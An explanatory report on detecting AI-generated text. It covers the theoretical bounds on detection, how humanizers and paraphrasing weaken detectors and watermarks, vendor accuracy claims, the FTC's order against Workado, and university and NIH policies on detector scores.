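A detector can catch 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate only if the total variation distance between human and AI writing is at least 0.89, so even a modest overlap between the two rules out that standard.

The theorem follows from arithmetic, but its assumption that better language models reduce the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI text is debatable. There are too many possible texts to compute this distance for real text, so Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption on simplified cases. In a toy language, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also sorted all tokens into five groups and compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and the distance fell as the models grew. Grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger. The GPT-2 models are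 also base models, and Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors judge base-model text mostly human. People usually humanize the output of instruction-tuned assistants, which is easier to recognize.

Measured detection rates give a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between humanized and human text, because TV is at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The final DAMAGE classifier caught 98.3% of the humanized essays at 5% false positives, so the TV between those essays and the human ones must be at least about 0.93, apart from sampling error. For the humanized texts in Humanize-16K, TV is at least 0.43, because Fast-DetectGPT with Triospect caught 44% at 1% false positives. Low detection rates don't give an upper bound. Pangram and GPTZero caught under 5% of Karr and colleagues' humanized AI abstracts, but a better detector might still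 find a difference that those two don't use.

#### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but apply it to collections of texts instead of single texts. If human and AI text differ at all, the TV between a collection of human samples and a collection of AI samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, which raises the ceiling on AUROC.

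Suppose, as an invented example, that 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human sentences contain some feature, and that a detector counts the sentences with that feature. Its AUROC is 0.55 on one sentence, which is close to a guess, but about 0.76 on 25 independent sentences and about 0.92 on 100. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between AI and human text. A humanizer that cuts the TV per sentence from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore makes the detector need about nine times as much text.

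Sentences in one essay aren't independent, since they share a topic and an author. A further theorem shows that the more samples such as these sentences depend on each other, the more of them a detector needs.

The experiments support the idea that detection improves with more text. With simple classifiers on GPT-2 text, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when the researchers gave them two independent samples from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts. The generators are old and the paraphraser was a light one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial humanizers.

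#### What the two results leave open

The two theorems don't contradict each other. Both use the same formula, one for a single text and the other for many. Applying either to humanized text requires knowing how far a particular humanizer's output is from the human writing it is compared with, and nobody knows that distance. It may also differ between types of text, such as chemistry abstracts and restaurant reviews, and between groups of writers.

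More samples also aren't always available. A platform checking whether an account is a bot can collect hundreds of posts, but a teacher usually has one essay of fixed length. Combining several essays works only if they come from the same source, and a student may humanize one and write the next unaided. The theorems also describe the best possible detector, which compares a text's exact probabilities under the human and AI distributions. Real detectors only approximate those probabilities, so a long text doesn't guarantee a good result. Pangram gave nearly all of Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts scores close to zero, and adding up many such scores would help little.

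Watermarking is meant to make AI text easier to tell from human text. A watermarked model favours certain words according to a secret pattern, which a matching detector can look for. Paraphrasing weakens this signal by replacing many of those words. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID, Google's watermark, on 200-token answers by a small Gemma model. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 87.6% of the answers before paraphrasing and 5.4% afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues found that one round of paraphrasing cut detection of a different watermark from 99.8% to between 55% and 81%, depending on the paraphraser, at a 1% false positive rate. Short texts lost the watermark more easily than long ones.

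### Vendors' updates in 2025 and 2026

Pangram released its first version aimed at humanizers in January 2025. Masrour (2025) claimed in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* that it caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. According to The Decoder, the company reports that Pangram 4, released in July 2026, catches 98.83% across 13 common humanizers. The same month, chief executive Max Spero said that in a preliminary test Pangram had caught most but not all of the AI text from a new humanizer for academic papers, according to a Chinese news report, *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* (李, 2026). He added that the company was designing an upgrade specifically for humanizers.

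GPTZero says it released 15 models in 2025, partly to keep up with new humanizing techniques. The company simulates rewriting internally and trains on the results. Thomas's *Detecting AI-Humanized Text* reports the company's own comparison of detectors on 1,000 AI texts that more than 12 paraphrasing tools had rewritten. GPTZero caught 93.5% of them, Originality.ai's "lite" model 57.3% and Pangram 3 50.2%.

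Each company comes out far ahead on a test it designed. GPTZero's page gives only detection rates, so a reader can't tell how many human texts each detector would have flagged at the same settings. GPTZero also chose the humanizers, and it trains its detector to catch this kind of rewriting. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas had found the opposite ranking with one humanizer. The two tests used different humanizers and different versions of both detectors, so both rankings could be right for their own conditions.

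Outside tests of the 2026 versions are scarce. *IdeaLens* reports a test of Pangram 4 on HART, a benchmark that includes humanized versions of its AI texts. Humanizing lowered Pangram's detection rate from 100% to 94.9%, and that of the open version of EditLens from 96.1% to 71.0%. The test isn't wholly independent, because one of the researchers, Jenna Russell, also worked on Pangram 4's technical report. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026 on AI passages written in imitation of 99 authors. Pangram missed 10.1% and GPTZero 10.8%, or 6.1% and 8.8% if a verdict of "mixed" counts as a detection. Epoch AI didn't use a humanizer, so the result shows only that neither detector is easily misled by an imitated style.

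Turnitin (2025) says it added "AI bypasser detection" on 27 August 2025. At launch the feature covered only English, according to News in the Channel's *Turnitin now includes AI Bypasser Detection*. The independent studies of humanized text by Jabarian and Imas, Russell and colleagues, and Karr and colleagues did not test Turnitin, so they don't show how well the feature works.

University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that the report and its highlighting would look the same after the update, and that they would have to resubmit older work to have it checked for humanizing. Turnitin updated its model again that November and left existing reports unchanged. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that a student's AI score might therefore differ between a draft submitted before the November update and the final version submitted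 after it.

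## What does a detector's result show about a single document?

A detection rate is the chance that a detector flags a text if AI wrote it. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the reverse, the chance that AI wrote the essay if the detector flagged it. That chance also depends on how many AI-written and human-written essays the teacher receives.

### A thousand submissions

Suppose a department receives 1,000 submissions. Students wrote 700 unaided and another 150 that an AI model then edited. An AI model wrote the remaining 150, and a humanizer reworded 50 of those. This mix is invented, but the flag rates are Pangram's on the 2013–2015 abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

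| Kind of text | Submissions | Flag rate | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 700 | 0% | 0 | 700 |
| AI-edited | 150 | 64.4% | 97 | 53 |
| Fully AI-generated | 100 | 97.4% | 97 | 3 |
| Humanized | 50 | 1.5% | 1 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 195 | 805 |

Half of the 195 flagged texts are students' own drafts that AI edited. If the department bans all use of AI, nearly every flag is correct. If it allows AI help with language, about half are. A flag raises the probability that AI wrote the draft from 15% to 50%, and the probability that AI affected the wording from 30% to nearly 100%.

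A higher threshold wouldn't separate the two groups. At least a quarter of the lightly rewritten abstracts had a Pangram score of 1.000, and so did at least three quarters of the fully generated ones. A department that acted only on scores of 1.000 would still flag at least about 38 of the 150 students who had used AI for editing.

The 1.5% rate for humanized text combines 918 abstracts in three groups of 306. Pangram flagged the humanized versions of 10 abstracts that a model had reworded, 4 that the model had reworded with access to the article, and none that the model had written from scratch. Only the last group matches the humanized row in the table, and using its 0% rate instead of 1.5% changes the totals by one text.

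The 0% false positive rate for unaided writing matters more. It comes from only 306 abstracts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At 1%, the detector would also flag seven students who had never used AI.

### Changing the mix

The next table keeps Pangram's flag rates and changes only the mix of submissions.

| Mix (unaided / edited / fully AI / humanized) | Flagged | Share of flags on edited human work | AI-written texts among those that pass |
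|---|---|---|---|
| 700 / 150 / 100 / 50 | 195 | 50% | 52 of 805 (6.4%) |
| 830 / 20 / 100 / 50 (little editing) | 111 | 12% | 52 of 889 (5.8%) |
| 500 / 350 / 100 / 50 (much editing) | 324 | 70% | 52 of 676 (7.7%) |
| 700 / 150 / 150 / 0 (no humanizers) | 243 | 40% | 4 of 757 (0.5%) |
| 700 / 150 / 30 / 120 (mostly humanized) | 128 | 76% | 119 of 872 (13.6%) |

The amount of editing mainly affects how to interpret a flag, while the amount of humanizing mainly affects how to interpret a clean result. AI wrote 15% of the submissions in both of the last two mixes. Without humanizers, a clean result lowers the probability of AI authorship from 15% to 0.5%. When most AI text is humanized, it lowers the probability only to 13.6%, so the teacher learns almost nothing from it. If a department announces that it uses a detector, more students may humanize their AI text.

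The choice of humanizer can matter as much as the mix. Pangram missed at most 5% of the texts humanized with the tool that Jabarian and Imas tested. If students used that tool, about five of the AI-written texts in the original mix would pass instead of 52.

### Setting a cap on false positives first

A department can't choose its mix of submissions, but it can limit false accusations by setting the highest false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%. Jabarian and Imas call this limit a policy cap. The department then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how many AI texts each one misses.

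The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across four AI models, before any humanizing.

| Detector | AI texts missed at a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero misses all AI text when false positives are capped at 0.5% and almost none when they are capped at 1%, because its scores bunch together. It flagged 0.71% of the human texts, about 14 of 1,992, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those 14 texts must have scored as high as any AI text, so GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. A buyer with a 1% cap would prefer GPTZero to Originality.ai for text from three of the four models, but a buyer with a 0.5% cap would rule GPTZero out.

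The study's 1,992 human texts were too few to test its strictest cap on the false-positive rate, 0.01%, because a single false flag would already be a rate of 0.05%.

A threshold that meets a cap on one kind of writing may not meet it on another, and Jabarian and Imas set and tested theirs on the same collection. Suppose the department uses old essays to set a threshold that meets a 1% cap, but 4% of its current students' unaided essays score above it. The department would then flag 28 unaided students instead of seven, and it couldn't detect the increase from the scores.

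Differences between groups of writers can be much larger than that. Mount Royal University (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native writers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. Those detectors are old, and newer ones may do better. But a cap on false positives set using the eighth-graders' essays would have looked safe while giving the non-native writers no protection.

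The cap also doesn't protect students who use AI for editing, although Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict one for schools partly to protect them. Pangram had no false positives on the 2013–2015 abstracts, which meets the strictest possible cap, but it still flagged 64.4% of the AI-edited versions. Those edits were heavier than a grammar check, so the advice may hold for lighter help. In the example, though, the cap limits only the errors in the unaided row, not the flags on edited work or the misses on humanized text.

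Jabarian and Imas expect their results to go out of date. They recommend routine audits, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks, with published results so that users can reset their thresholds.

### The FTC's order against Workado

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over its claim that its detector was more than 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned the model only for academic writing, but its customers were submitting marketing content. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time. If the test used only AI text, as that wording suggests, 53% is the detection rate, and the false-positive rate is unknown.

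The Commission approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order settles the FTC's allegations. It allows Workado to make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It doesn't ban the detector. According to the FTC, Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim, and most of its terms were to last 20 years.

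The order binds only Workado, but other vendors could face similar complaints if they advertise a single accuracy figure for all kinds of writing. It provides no way to check whether a particular detector result is right.

### What universities, journals and funders do with scores

Many universities have stopped using detectors or limit what a score can be used for. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Vice Provost Davis (2026) told Washington State University instructors that the university had ended its contract for Turnitin's detector. The university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in fall 2024, and Davis estimated that a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,485 false flags. The estimate is somewhat too high, because a false-positive rate applies only to the assessments that students wrote themselves.

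Davis also reported that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI use in 2023–2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Instructors brought these cases even though university policy already prohibited cases built on a detector alone. The 33% figure doesn't show how often the detector was wrong, since some of the cleared students may have used AI.

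Some faculty objected. The WSU Faculty Senate post *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) argues that much of the memo's case rests on a use of the software that the rules already prohibited. Some instructors had used a flag as a reason to compare a submission with the student's earlier work. The post also raises the question of how the university measured the student distress that Davis cited.

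Other universities have made similar decisions:

- **Canada:** The University of Waterloo switched off Turnitin's detector in September 2025. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English among the reasons. In August 2026, a working group at Mount Royal University advised instructors to avoid detectors and said it would recommend disabling Turnitin's.
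- **United States:** Davis lists six other research universities that have banned the software in misconduct cases, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a wider trend.
- **South Africa:** The University of the Witwatersrand has never used detectors, according to ITWeb, but three other universities treat reports as supporting information.
- **United Kingdom:** HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), published by a higher-education think tank, calls on universities to stop using detection as primary evidence until independent tests have validated the tools. It also wants the national quality agency and the student complaints body to state jointly that a score alone can't justify discipline.

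Some colleges still act on a detector's score. Geneva College, for example, investigates any paper with a Turnitin AI percentage of 25 or more, according to *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), which argues against any use of detectors in education.

The National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2025), is the largest US funder of medical research. Since September 2025, it has refused to treat applications as original if AI "substantially developed" them or any of their sections, and it uses detection technology to look for such applications. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, and it can withhold future awards or end the grant. However, NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows AI for limited parts of the work, to reduce the administrative burden. A reviewer therefore has to tell limited help from substantial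 development, and in the example above a flagged document was about equally likely to have had either.

In a May reminder, NIH (2026) asked researchers to describe their use of AI in manuscripts and to check whether a journal accepts disclosed use or prohibits AI-generated text. A detector score can't show whether an author followed such rules, because it can't establish what the author did or disclosed.

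### One input, or none?

The case for keeping detectors is that flags help instructors choose which submissions to check. In the original mix, an instructor who checked 195 submissions at random would find about 29 written by AI, compared with 98 among the 195 flagged submissions. If institutions use detectors at all, Karr and colleagues accept this use, but only alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. They would allow sanctions only when human judgment also supports a finding that the student didn't put in appropriate effort.

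Bassett and colleagues object that nobody can verify a flag outside a laboratory, because the true origin of a student's essay is unknown. They argue that the usual checks aren't independent of the flag. An instructor who looks for typical AI phrases after seeing a high score will probably find some, since people use them too. A second detector may share the first one's flaws. A student's style may have changed for innocent reasons since their earlier work. A student may also confess under pressure.

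They also argue that a score can't meet the standard of proof that many universities use, which is that misconduct is more likely than not. Their example is a detector that flags 1% of human papers and 90% of AI papers. If 10 of 1,000 papers are AI-generated, a flag is correct 47.6% of the time. With 100 AI papers the figure is 90.9%, and with 300 it is 97.5%. A university doesn't know how many of its papers are AI-generated, so it doesn't know which figure applies.

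This argument is weaker than it looks for fully AI-generated text. At those rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong once about 1.1% of papers are AI-generated, and the share is probably higher at most universities. Bassett and colleagues also make a stronger objection, that the calculation assumes every paper is either human or AI. Once students also use AI for editing, as in the first table, even a detector with no false positives on unaided work may be right only half the time about who wrote the draft.

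Misses would remain a problem even if false positives disappeared. In another of their examples, a detector flags 23 of 50 reports, all correctly, but misses 11 others that AI wrote. The 23 students face discipline, while the 11 get marks for their reports. Bassett and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly identify students who lack the skill or the tools to avoid them. In the original mix above, the detector flagged 97 of the 100 students who submitted raw AI text, but only one of the 50 who used a humanizer.

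The two positions partly overlap. Bassett and colleagues want detectors out of education, but they include detector results in a list of indicators that "may warrant further investigation", and they accept that a student's inability to explain their own work is strong evidence. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether evidence found after a flag can be independent of the flag. Drafts and revision histories are weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI agents can now write and revise a document in stages, leaving a history that looks human. A student's explanation of their work is harder to fake, and a teacher could ask everyone for one, which would remove the need for a detector. That takes time, however, and the faculty at Washington State point out that some online and writing-heavy courses can't easily move to in-person assessment.
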